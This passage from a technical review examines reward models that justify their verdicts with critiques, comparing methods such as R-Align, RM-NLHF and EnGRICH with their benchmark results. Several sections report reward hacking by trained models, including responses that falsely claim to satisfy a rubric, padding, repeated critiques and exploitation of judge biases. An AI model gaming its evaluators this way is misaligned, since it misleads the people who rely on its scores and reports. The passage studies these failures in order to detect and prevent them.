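$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is still 1 or 0. $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k} P_k \, m_k$$

$H$ is the number of human reasons, $m_k$ is 1 if the model's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the model's first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose reviewers gave four reasons and the model gives three, and only its first and third match. The reward for reasons is (1 + 0.67)/4, or 0.42. Moving the unmatched reason to the end raises it to (1 + 1)/4, or 0.50. In either case, a wrong verdict reduces the total to zero.

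This changes the incentive in the advertisement example. If the reasons from careful checking score 0.50 and those based on layout score 0.05, the reward is 0.77 × 0.50, or about 0.39, for checking and about 0.04 for looking at the layout.

An unmatched reason at the end of the list does not lower the reward, and one that matches by luck raises it. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited the model to a fixed number of reasons in testing but not in training, so the model had an incentive to keep adding guesses. The RightDiff reward model padded its lists this way when its developers removed a similar limit.

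With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose from 0.251 to 0.372 on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.239 to 0.253 on creative writing. The model seems to have learned mostly what HelpSteer3's reviewers tend to notice. The combined reward did prevent the decline on creative writing that came with verdict-only training.

After training, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, and 98.7% of reasons cited specific evidence. This is partly because the researchers had GPT-5 filter the list of human reasons, keeping concrete ones backed by evidence and dropping generic remarks, which left little for vague praise to match.

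The verdicts also improved. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content when the style varies, and JudgeBench consists of hard questions about knowledge and reasoning.

| Reward model | Trained on | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdicts × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts | 84.9 | 75.7 |
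| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdicts × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The comparison is fairly clean because the two versions of each model differed only in their reward. But the reviewers' reasons contain information that the labels lack, and the gain may come as much from that information as from any new tendency to check. Some of the subsets are also small. The larger model's score on JudgeBench's code questions rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, which is consistent with eight more correct answers out of 42.

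The researchers then trained a policy with each version of the larger reward model and tested the results on Arena Hard v2, where a language-model judge compares answers to difficult requests. On creative writing, the policy scored 41.1% before training, 62.0% after training with the verdict-only version and 69.1% after training with the other version. On hard prompts, the corresponding scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%. The confidence intervals of the two trained policies overlap on hard prompts but not on creative writing.

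The policy gained most on creative writing, where the reward model's agreement with human reasons had barely improved. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that writing requests often contain strict requirements, such as a word limit, that a verdict-only reward model doesn't check. If so, the reward model became better at checking requirements in general, which is more useful than learning to list the points a reviewer would.

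When only the reasons were rewarded, the verdicts stopped following from them, because the reward did not depend on the verdict. A related experiment in the paper on natural language feedback kept the verdict reward but also rewarded good critiques that ended in the wrong verdict. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.8%, and critique quality stagnated or declined late in training.

### A pass or fail for the whole critique

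R-Align (Lai et al.) uses a stricter rule. The reward model gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rates its critique as capturing the main argument of a reference explanation. Otherwise it gets 0, even if its verdict is right.

The rule needs a reference for every training comparison. Gemini-3-Pro wrote these references the same way it wrote those for the tests, using human reviews where they existed and the labels otherwise. The table shows spurious correctness, the percentage of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match the reference.

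| Model | Test | Before training | Verdict reward | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | RewardBench2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | RewardBench2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

Training on verdicts made the 14-billion-parameter model's reasons worse on all three tests but changed the smaller model's very little. The decline that Wang, Liu and colleagues observed is therefore real, but it doesn't always happen. It may depend on how good the reasons were before training, since the larger model's were better to begin with.

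R-Align lowered spurious correctness every time. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references for both training and testing and judged the test, so the reward model may have partly learned what Gemini-3-Pro tends to mention. That can't easily explain all of the improvement, because the gap between R-Align and the verdict reward was about as large on HelpSteer3, where the references come from human reviews, as on PPE-Preference, where they don't.

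R-Align had less effect on the verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter model was right 75.5% of the time after verdict-only training and 76.3% after R-Align. The policies that Lai and colleagues trained with these reward models differed more. They started from the same Qwen3-8B policy, which averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks.

| Reward model used to train the policy | 8B reward model | 14B reward model |
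|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the reward model to give better verdicts barely helped the policy, and with the smaller reward model it made the policy slightly worse. R-Align's advantage came largely from two tests of general conversation. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the policy trained with the smaller R-Align model scored 26.9, below both the policy trained with the verdict-trained version (30.3) and the starting policy (32.0).

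### Making a few human critiques go further

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets have none. RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (January 2026), trains on 164,000 comparisons and takes its human critiques from one dataset, HelpSteer3. EnGRICH, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, uses 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 have human critiques. Both methods add a bonus for the critique to the verdict reward:

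$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda q & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the critique, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. A right verdict with worthless reasons still earns 1, but would earn nothing under R-Align or the multiplied reward. This gives the model a steadier signal early in training, when few critiques are good, but it still reinforces lucky guesses.

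In RM-NLHF, $q$ is either 1 or 0. GPT-5 mini extracts the core arguments from the human critique and the model's critique, leaving out minor complaints, and computes an F1 score for how well they match. The model receives the bonus if the score is above 0.5.

For comparisons without a human critique, a separate network called MetaRM estimates the bonus from the two responses and the model's critique. It learns from HelpSteer3, where the right answer is known. The reward model's critiques change as it trains, and a MetaRM trained only at the start became steadily less accurate. Updating MetaRM at every step prevented this. Giving the bonus only on comparisons with human critiques, and using the plain verdict reward elsewhere, did worse than using no bonus at all, which the researchers attribute to conflicting reward signals.

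RM-NLHF raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8% instead of 63.4% because its average omits one benchmark, WPB, on which the model scored 55.2%. When the researchers trained two policies, one with each reward model, four language-model judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers 52% of the time on average and the other policy's 39%. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so its advantage didn't come from length.

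RM-NLHF's critiques were more varied and more critical than those of the model trained only on verdicts. They used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" were relatively more common in them, while the verdict-only model used "comprehensive" and "clear" more. Its heavier use of praise fits the rise in one-sided praise that Wang, Liu and colleagues measured.

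Rewarding critiques gave the model new ways to gain reward without improving. The researchers first scored critiques by recall, the share of human arguments that the critiques contained. The model then made too many complaints, and its benchmark results got worse. Switching to F1 solved that problem, but in long training runs the model began repeating the same critique, which raised the critique reward while the verdict reward fell. The researchers had to instruct GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

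### Points that a critique should cover

EnGRICH keeps more of the detail in a human critique. One network, the rubric generator, reads a comparison and lists up to five points that a good critique should make, for example, that response A exceeds the word limit. A second network marks each point as matched, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique. The F1 score calculated from these marks is $q$.

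The rubric generator first learns from points that Qwen3.7-Max, a larger language model, extracted from the human critiques. It then keeps training alongside the reward model. On comparisons with a human critique, it earns reward if its list of points ranks the reward model's critiques in the same order as the human points do. On the other 48,000, it earns reward if its list scores critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. For most of the data, a "good point" is therefore increasingly one that goes with the right verdict. Only the fifth of the data with human critiques keeps the lists close to what reviewers say.

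EnGRICH also uses comparisons for which all eight of the reward model's verdicts are wrong. These verdicts all get the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. EnGRICH therefore shows the model one of its critiques with the marked list of points, but not the right verdict, and asks for a revision. If the new verdict is right, the revision replaces the original critique, and the model trains on the revision as if it had written it without help.

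Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with the earlier methods. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Verdict reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| MetaJudge reward for reasons | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Only EnGRICH clearly beat the verdict reward. The MetaJudge reward needs human reasons for every comparison, so it had 12,000 comparisons to learn from, while the verdict reward had 60,000. Nearly matching the verdict reward with a fifth of the data is a respectable result, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the gains in the MetaJudge experiment. RM-NLHF did not clearly beat the verdict reward even with all 60,000 comparisons, although it was originally tested with a larger dataset and different models. Li and colleagues ran every method themselves and give no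 margins of error, so the small differences in the middle of the table mean little.

Experiments with parts of EnGRICH removed show that rewarding the critique helps. Without the critique bonus, Gemma3-12B's average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 68.2%, and the share of its correct verdicts with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. But when the rubric generator received no training beyond its initial training on human critiques, accuracy fell to 66.7%, lower than with the plain verdict reward. EnGRICH's advantage therefore depends heavily on adapting its rubrics to new comparisons, most of which provide only verdicts to learn from.

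EnGRICH's reward model also had an advantage in training a small policy. The policy scored 84.8% on IFEval before training, 87.1% after training with EnGRICH's reward model, and between 83.6% and 84.1% after training with the three others.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

A critique can also earn reward for what it helps another model do. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa et al., 2026) trains a critic, a model that writes critiques, by having a policy revise its response after reading each critique. The method needs no human critiques.

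The first experiment tested whether good critiques are useful in general or only to particular policies. When a larger critic replaced a small one, a language-model judge rated the critiques higher, but the policy's revisions hardly improved on average. When a larger model revised the response using the same critiques, it followed the advice more closely and improved the response more. A correct critique can require a change that the policy is unable to make.

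The quality of the revision alone is therefore a poor reward. A strong policy may fix a response without following the advice, and the critic would get the credit. Kim and colleagues use a judge that reads the request, the original response, the critique and the revision together. It rates four things:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness
- whether the policy followed it
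- whether the criticised aspect improved
- whether the critique and revision remained faithful to the request

The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. The critic writes several critiques of the same response, and GRPO reinforces the higher-scoring ones. Next, the policy uses the improved critic's critiques to revise more responses, and DPO trains it to prefer successful revisions to its first attempts. The two steps alternate because advice that helped the policy early in training may later be redundant.

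With this co-evolution, an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, rose from 72.3 to 76.7. Kim and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter critic was more useful than an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, and than critics they trained to maximise only the quality of the critique or only the quality of the revision.

Their finding about strong policies complicates one piece of evidence for RM-NLHF. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using RM-NLHF's critiques, and 87.2% of the revised programs passed their tests, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the verdict-only model. Its instructions were to change only what the critiques called for. If it also fixed other problems it noticed, the pass rates are weaker evidence of the critiques' quality, though the difference between them still favours RM-NLHF.

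Rewarding critiques for usefulness is sensible when they serve as advice, but it separates them even further from the score. Kim and colleagues' critic doesn't need to give a verdict at all. A reward model whose critiques were rewarded this way would learn to mention whatever the policy could most easily improve. For the library summary, that might be a clumsy phrase, even if the score was low because of the wrong month.

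### Checking the checker

All of these rewards rely on another model to judge whether a critique is good. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model from 2025, applies the same idea to proofs. A verifier looks for faults in a proof, and a meta-verifier checks the verifier's findings. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, the meta-verifier is meant to penalize the verifier for reporting faults that don't exist.

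For example, a proof might divide by $x$ without ruling out that $x$ is zero. A verifier could correctly reject the proof but cite a sign error that isn't there. Rewarding the verdict alone would reinforce this false criticism. A meta-verifier can check the cited line, find that the sign is correct and lower the verifier's reward. Another verifier that points out the division by $x$ can get credit even if no human reviewer mentioned that fault.

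This works only if the meta-verifier can tell whether a complaint is true, which is easier when the complaint is about a step in a proof than about the tone of a letter. The RM-NLHF study labelled 49 critiques from HelpSteer3 as sound or flawed, then tested how often language models agreed with those labels.

| Model | Judging the critique directly (%) | Comparing its core arguments with a human critique (%) |
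|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 73 |

The sample is small, but every model did much better with a human critique to compare against. GPT-4o mini's 27% is worse than guessing, which could happen if most of the critiques were flawed and it approved nearly all of them. Newer models may be better at judging critiques directly, but a reward based on such judgements would still teach the reward model to write critiques whose flaws the checker can't detect.

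### Better reviews or more honest ones

None of these rewards depends on how the reward model reached its verdict, so they don't ensure that its critiques are faithful. They could even make critiques less informative about the score. Suppose a reward model favours long responses and writes that "Response B is more detailed". This is a poor reason, but it may be the real one, and it gives developers a clue to the bias. A reward for matching human reasons discourages the model from writing this. If the reward doesn't also remove the preference for length, the critiques will look better but the bias will be harder to find. Vague praise nearly disappeared in the MetaJudge experiment, but this could have happened whether or not the underlying bias was removed.

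The models are unlikely to have learned only to write better justifications for the same verdicts, mainly because the verdicts improved too. RM-Bench presents good and bad responses in three styles, from concise text to long, formatted answers, so a model that judges by style will often fail. The multiplied reward raised RM-Bench scores by 3.1 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger one. EnGRICH's accuracy also fell when Li and colleagues removed the reward for critiques.

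This answers part of the objection. Learning to name real faults probably makes a model better at noticing them, and the verdict can benefit because the same network produces both the critique and the verdict. But the verdict could improve this way without depending on the critique, and the critique could still omit whatever decided the verdict. Accuracy also improves less consistently than agreement with reviewers, as the comparison by Li and colleagues shows.

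Rationale consistency and spurious correctness can't show whether training makes critiques more faithful, because both compare one text with another. Researchers could settle this by applying the editing tests for faithfulness to the same reward model before training, after training on verdicts alone, and after training on both verdicts and reasons. For each critique, they would repair the fault it cites in the losing response and measure how far the model's preference for the winner falls, subtracting the effect of an unrelated edit of similar size. In a separate test, they would pad the losing response with text that adds nothing, to see whether length still influences the verdict when the critiques no longer mention it.

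In the table below, the rationale consistency figures come from the MetaJudge experiment and the rest are invented. The last two rows show by how many percentage points the model's preference for the winner falls.

| Measurement | Before training | After, if the stated reasons drive the verdict more | After, if only the reviews improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
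| Effect of repairing the cited fault | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Effect of padding the losing response | 20 | 5 | 20 |

If a critique only praises the winner, it gives the researchers no fault to repair, so they would have to remove the praised feature instead. Praise-only critiques made up 62% of the reasons after verdict-only training and almost none after training on both, so leaving them out would bias the comparison.

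## What can go wrong when a policy is trained on self-explained rewards

Sometimes a policy gains reward without the improvement that the reward is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score that a language-model judge gives to response $y$ as

$$J(x, y) = q(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

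where $q$ is the true quality, $B$ is what the judge's biases add, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$. A rising reward doesn't distinguish this from a rise in $q$.

Researchers have seen some policies get worse while their reward rose, and others learn to claim merits that their answers lack. Arithmetic implies a further risk that rewards for each token favour long passages, but Text2Grad's results don't show whether this happened. The evidence that critiques can mislead human reviewers, or that several models can share one mistake, is less direct.

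### Two reward models with the same accuracy

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B are almost equally good at picking the better of two responses. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3, RewardBench2 and PPE-Preference differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lai and colleagues used each of them to train a copy of the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's response with one from a third model. The policy received +1 if its response was preferred and −1 otherwise.

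The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of conversation, science, mathematics, code and instruction-following kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model but collapsed with RRM-32B. A developer could not have foreseen the collapse from the reward models' benchmark accuracies or the reward curves.

Lai and colleagues blame spurious correctness (right verdicts with reasons that don't match a reference), which was higher for RRM-32B on all three datasets. They argue that the policy learned to exploit the poor criteria behind those verdicts. For example, a reward model that favours bulleted lists may do well on a benchmark in which the better answers tend to have them. But a policy can learn to put a list in every answer, so that lists no longer indicate quality. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*,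 argue similarly that training moves the policy towards text unlike anything the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

The collapse was measured, but its cause was inferred by comparing two models that also differ in other ways. RRM-32B is a specialised reward model with more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-14B, which is a general-purpose model from the same family as the policy. Qwen3-14B may have favoured answers that came naturally to a Qwen model and so left the policy's abilities intact. Lai and colleagues also print no answers from the collapsed policy, so it is unclear which cue the policy exploited. Extreme length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an answer automatically earned −1 if it was more than 40% to 60% longer than its competitor, with the exact limit depending on the competitor's length.

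### How well reasons predict the policy's results

Lai and colleagues then compared more reward models. Across these models, they correlated the trained policy's average score with two benchmark results: how often the reward model's verdict was right, and how often both its verdict and its reasons were right. The table's columns without RRM-32B are new calculations from the six trained policies whose scores the paper lists in full.

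| Test of the reward model | Verdict right: published correlation | Verdict right: without RRM-32B | Both right: published correlation | Both right: without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy appears to be a poor predictor of how a policy will turn out largely because the published figures include one reward model, RRM-32B. Without it, accuracy is a fairly good predictor, although reasons are still a better one on every test. Six policies are too few to establish the size of the difference, and two of them come from R-Align, which trains reward models specifically to match reference reasons.

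The correlations can also be used to estimate roughly how bad the collapse was. Assuming that the policy trained by RRM-32B averages about 54.8, a calculation with seven policies matches five of the six published correlations. That average is about four points below the policy trained by Qwen3-14B (59.1) but slightly above the untrained policy (53.9). If this estimate is right, either the policy lost most of what it had gained in training, or the researchers measured its score before the decline had ended.

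An average can also hide worse results on some tests. The next table splits the eight tests behind these averages into five whose answers a program can check (mathematics, science, code and instruction-following) and three conversation tests scored by language-model judges.

| Reward model used to train the policy | Average of five checkable tests | Average of three conversation tests |
|---|---|---|
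| None (untrained policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, trained with R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, trained with R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 |

All four trained policies got better at conversation and worse, on average, at tasks with checkable answers. The largest single loss was on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, where the score fell from 67.6 to 58.3 with the smaller verdict-trained reward model. With R-Align, it fell only to 64.2. Lai and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, meaning that training on human preferences reduces specialised ability. The prompts came from a collection of human preferences between chatbots, so some shift towards conversation is natural. But the judges in the conversation tests may share biases with the reward models, in which case part of the gain is reward hacking.

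### Retraining a reward model against its own biases

Developers who know which cue a reward model overvalues can train it to ignore that cue. He et al. used RewardExplainer, their method of testing explanations by editing responses, to find such cues in three conventional reward models. They sampled 50 response pairs per model and kept an explanation only if the reward model had disagreed with the human preference and the explanation passed both editing tests.

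A language model merged the results into a list of six suspected biases, which were that RM-Mistral favoured padding, polished vocabulary, repetition of the user's own details, unrequested extra topics, firm wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. Some are subtle. The paper illustrates firm wording by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy."

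To create training data, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to add one of these features to the worse response in human-labelled pairs, leaving the better one unchanged. A second GPT-4o call checked that only the worse response had the feature and that the other response was still better. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each reward model. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and fine-tuned each reward model on the mixture. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of each on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

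RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, while JudgeBench tests general judgement. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Reward model | Version | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | With targeted pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
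| RM-Mistral | Original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| RM-Mistral | With targeted pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | With targeted pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The control, which used only ordinary pairs, produced 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork started with higher scores and changed by about one point or less. Its score on the part of RewardHackBench that covers flattery of the user fell slightly, from 79.5 to 77.1.

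These tests evaluate reward models on fixed responses, and the same kind of test failed to predict the collapse under RRM-32B. He and colleagues didn't train a policy with the repaired models, so their results don't show whether a policy would gain less from the old biases or find new ones. *CARE* (2026) addresses the second possibility, for judges that score against a rubric, by updating the rubric during training. It rewrites a requirement that the policy has learned to exploit or adds one for behaviour that the rubric didn't cover.

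Reward models that write critiques would also benefit from this kind of search, since their critiques may not mention the bias.

### Long praise and short errors

Text2Grad creates another incentive by counting every marked token equally when it turns marks into rewards. A praised passage of 20 tokens adds 20, while a two-token error subtracts only 2, however serious it is. A summary could give the wrong month for the library's reopening, the fact its readers most need, and still earn +18.

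The policy would earn even more by keeping the passage and correcting the month, but the rule's penalty for errors is small compared with its reward for length. Suppose an added sentence would earn +20 but might contain a two-token error. Under Text2Grad's rule, adding it would increase the total reward even if the error were certain. If a clean sentence instead earned +1 and a faulty one −1, as with the factuality rewards in the study by Wu, Hu and colleagues, adding it would increase the expected reward only if the chance of an error were below 50%.

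Discounting reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, the 20 praised tokens together contribute

$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{19} \approx 12.8$$

to the advantage of the first of them, while the two wrong tokens contribute −1.95 to the advantage of the first wrong one. If the error comes immediately before the praise and the value estimates are zero, the first wrong token has an advantage of about +9.6, and training reinforces it. An accurate value network would prevent this, but it doesn't change which responses have the highest total reward.

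In Text2Grad's summarisation data, the imbalance is milder than in this example. The longest good phrase has 27 tokens, but GPT-4o was allowed to mark at most two phrases of each kind, and the scores of an average good phrase and an average poor one add up to only +1.7. The prompt for open-ended answers doesn't limit the number of phrases. In a sample of those answers, GPT-4o marked 1.4 good phrases for every poor one. The reward model that learned from it marked 1.8, which increases the reward for long answers even more.

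Wang and colleagues don't report whether their policies' responses got longer, but their BERTScore results suggest that the summaries didn't fill up with padding. BERTScore compares the meaning of words in a summary with those in a human-written reference. Precision, which falls if a summary contains material that the reference lacks, rose from 0.865 before reinforcement learning to 0.903. Recall rose less, from 0.885 to 0.902. There is no similar evidence for the open-ended answers, where the incentive to pad should be stronger.

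Several changes to the rule would reduce the incentive. The table applies them to two invented responses. The long one has 20 praised tokens and a fatal two-token error, and the short one has six praised tokens and no error.

| Reward rule | Long response with the error | Short response without it |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 per token | +18 | +6 |
| ±1 per span, divided among its tokens | 0 | +1 |
| ±1 per token, with fatal errors counted tenfold | 0 | +6 |
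| ±1 per token, plus ±10 for the whole response | +8 | +16 |

All three alternatives rank the short response first, but each has a drawback. With a fixed reward per span, the policy earns more by producing many short praised phrases instead of a few long ones. A mistaken mark on a single word also counts as much as a correct mark on a whole sentence. Weighting by severity requires the reward model to judge how serious an error is, and heavier penalties can make a policy overly cautious, as they did in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

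A score for the whole response is the most useful addition for summaries, because it can also penalize omissions, which have no span. It has to be large enough to change the ranking, and in this example anything below ±6 would leave the long response ahead. It also brings back the single number that span rewards were meant to improve on, but only as a check on the total.

Wang and colleagues didn't test any of these alternatives. They tried weights that decline within each span, but those shrink praise and penalties by the same proportion, to +11 and −1.1 in this example, so the ratio stays ten to one.

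### Responses that praise themselves

The policy writes the response that the reward model reads, so the response can include claims about how good its answer is. o3-mini accepted such a claim when it credited an advertisement's heading for mentioning the character limit.

Any reward model that reads text can be misled by a response's claims about itself, and writing a critique may make this worse. If a response includes the statement that it covers every requirement, the reward model can repeat that statement in its critique as a reason for a high score. Checking that the critique's quotations appear in the response wouldn't catch this, because the statement does appear there. If Text2Grad's reward model marked such a statement as good, every token in it would receive a reward of +1, and the policy would learn to write more statements like it. This failure is hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues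 did not observe it.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) followed a policy that was trained first on examples and then through reinforcement learning on a judge's rubric scores. As reinforcement learning went on, the policy's responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation it asked for. The judge could still give these responses high scores.

The researchers then regraded training responses, telling the judge to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content requirement it marked as met. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some of that drop may come from the new instructions being stricter in general, and regrading responses without such claims would show how much. The researchers also screened the training responses with keywords, so the drop may be larger than it would be for a random sample.

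Like *OPD Before RL*, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this behaviour. It cites an earlier study in which models wrote long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge. That study's remedy was to add rubric requirements that penalize the behaviour. This helps with known tricks, but each new trick needs another requirement.

Asking the judge for evidence is a more general defence. In Proof-Before-Preference, the judge must quote passages before it gives a verdict. The quotation has to come from the work itself, because a sentence stating that all the sources agree is not evidence that they do. In *OPD Before RL*, most of the drop in scores came from the judge's new instructions, not from the later checks on its quotations. When a program can test a claim directly, for instance by counting characters or running code, the reward model doesn't need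 to rely on the policy's account.

### Human reviewers who read the critique

A critique should make it easier for people to notice when a reward model has gone wrong, but it can also lead a reviewer to accept a mistake they would have questioned without it. The two effects need separate measurements, because a reviewer can find more errors overall while becoming less likely to find the ones the critique misses.

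In the experiment by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, labelers found more of the planted flaws when they had model-written critiques, which is encouraging on the first point. Results were more mixed in OpenAI's 2024 study of CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, evidently because they rejected some of its false complaints.

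Neither result shows how people would review a reward model during training, because both critics assisted a reviewer, whereas a reward model's critique justifies a score that the policy is trained to raise. A developer who inspects the highest-scoring responses will also see a biased sample. If the policy has learned to exploit a weakness in the reward model, the responses that do so will be concentrated there, with critiques that praise them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work that found rewards to be least reliable at high scores. A critic that is right 90% of the time on ordinary responses could be wrong about most of the responses the developer inspects.

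Text2Grad's human evaluation can't show whether its critiques help or mislead reviewers, because it had no comparison group that saw the response alone. A better experiment would give reviewers responses with known errors and randomly show them no critique, an accurate one, or a confident one that overlooks the error. If reviewers who saw the critique that overlooks the error found it less often than reviewers who saw no critique, the critique would have misled them. The responses should come from late in a policy's training, when reward hacking is most likely.

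Until such evidence exists for a given reward model, an easy precaution is to have reviewers judge the response before they see the critique. They can then use the critique to look for anything they missed, and the developers have a record of what the reviewers changed after reading it.

### When one model teaches, explains and judges

Checks by other models have a similar problem if those models make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders label responses as good or bad, and each is wrong about 10% of them. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of responses and are right about nearly 99% of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only 90% of the time. So high agreement can mean that the second grader adds no information.

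In Text2Grad, GPT-4o wrote the annotations used to train the reward model. It also compared the reward model trained on annotations it had reasoned about first with one trained on annotations written without that reasoning. It preferred the first by 62% to 29% on summaries and by 72% to 21% on code. If GPT-4o overrates a certain kind of phrase, it will label such phrases as good, the reward model will learn to do the same, and GPT-4o will rate the result highly. Pan and colleagues list models' preference for their own output among the known biases of AI feedback.

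The paper's estimates of annotation quality vary greatly with who is checking. Wang and colleagues write that fewer than 3% of GPT-4o's annotations are incorrect. They also report a separate analysis in which the marked phrases in summaries were 93% to 96% accurate, but they don't name the judge. The human raters were stricter, approving 86% for summaries.

R-Align has the same weakness, since Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the references and judged the matches. Lai and colleagues also chose the cheaper checker they used in training by how often it agreed with Gemini-3-Pro, which favours a checker that makes the same mistakes. In RewardExplainer, GPT-4o both inserted the biases into the training responses and confirmed that the insertion had worked.

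One partial remedy is to add a judge from a different developer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 training steps with both the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family. If the first judge's scores keep rising and the second's don't, the policy is probably overfitting to the first. The method also counts how many requirements the first judge marks as met but the second doesn't. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth, but argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a growing gap, since it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

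That holds for a constant bias, but not for a cue that the policy uses more and more. Let $u$ be how much the policy uses the cue, and let $a$ and $b$ be how much the cue raises the scores of the first and second judge. With true quality $q$, the gap between the scores is

$$(q + a u) - (q + b u) = (a - b)\,u$$

If both judges favor confident wording equally, then $a = b$ and the gap stays at zero while both scores rise. The second judge reveals only biases it doesn't share with the first, and models from different developers may still have learned from similar text and human preferences.

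Tests that don't use a language model's opinion are less vulnerable to these problems. For Text2Grad, these tests include unit tests for code, multiple-choice science questions and comparisons with human-written summaries, though the comparisons are limited by their reliance on word matching. The policy's gain over PPO on code is therefore stronger evidence than GPT-4's preference for its summaries, because a program that fails its tests gets no credit for how it is written. Many open-ended tasks have no such test, so people would have to judge a sample of responses without seeing the scores or critiques.
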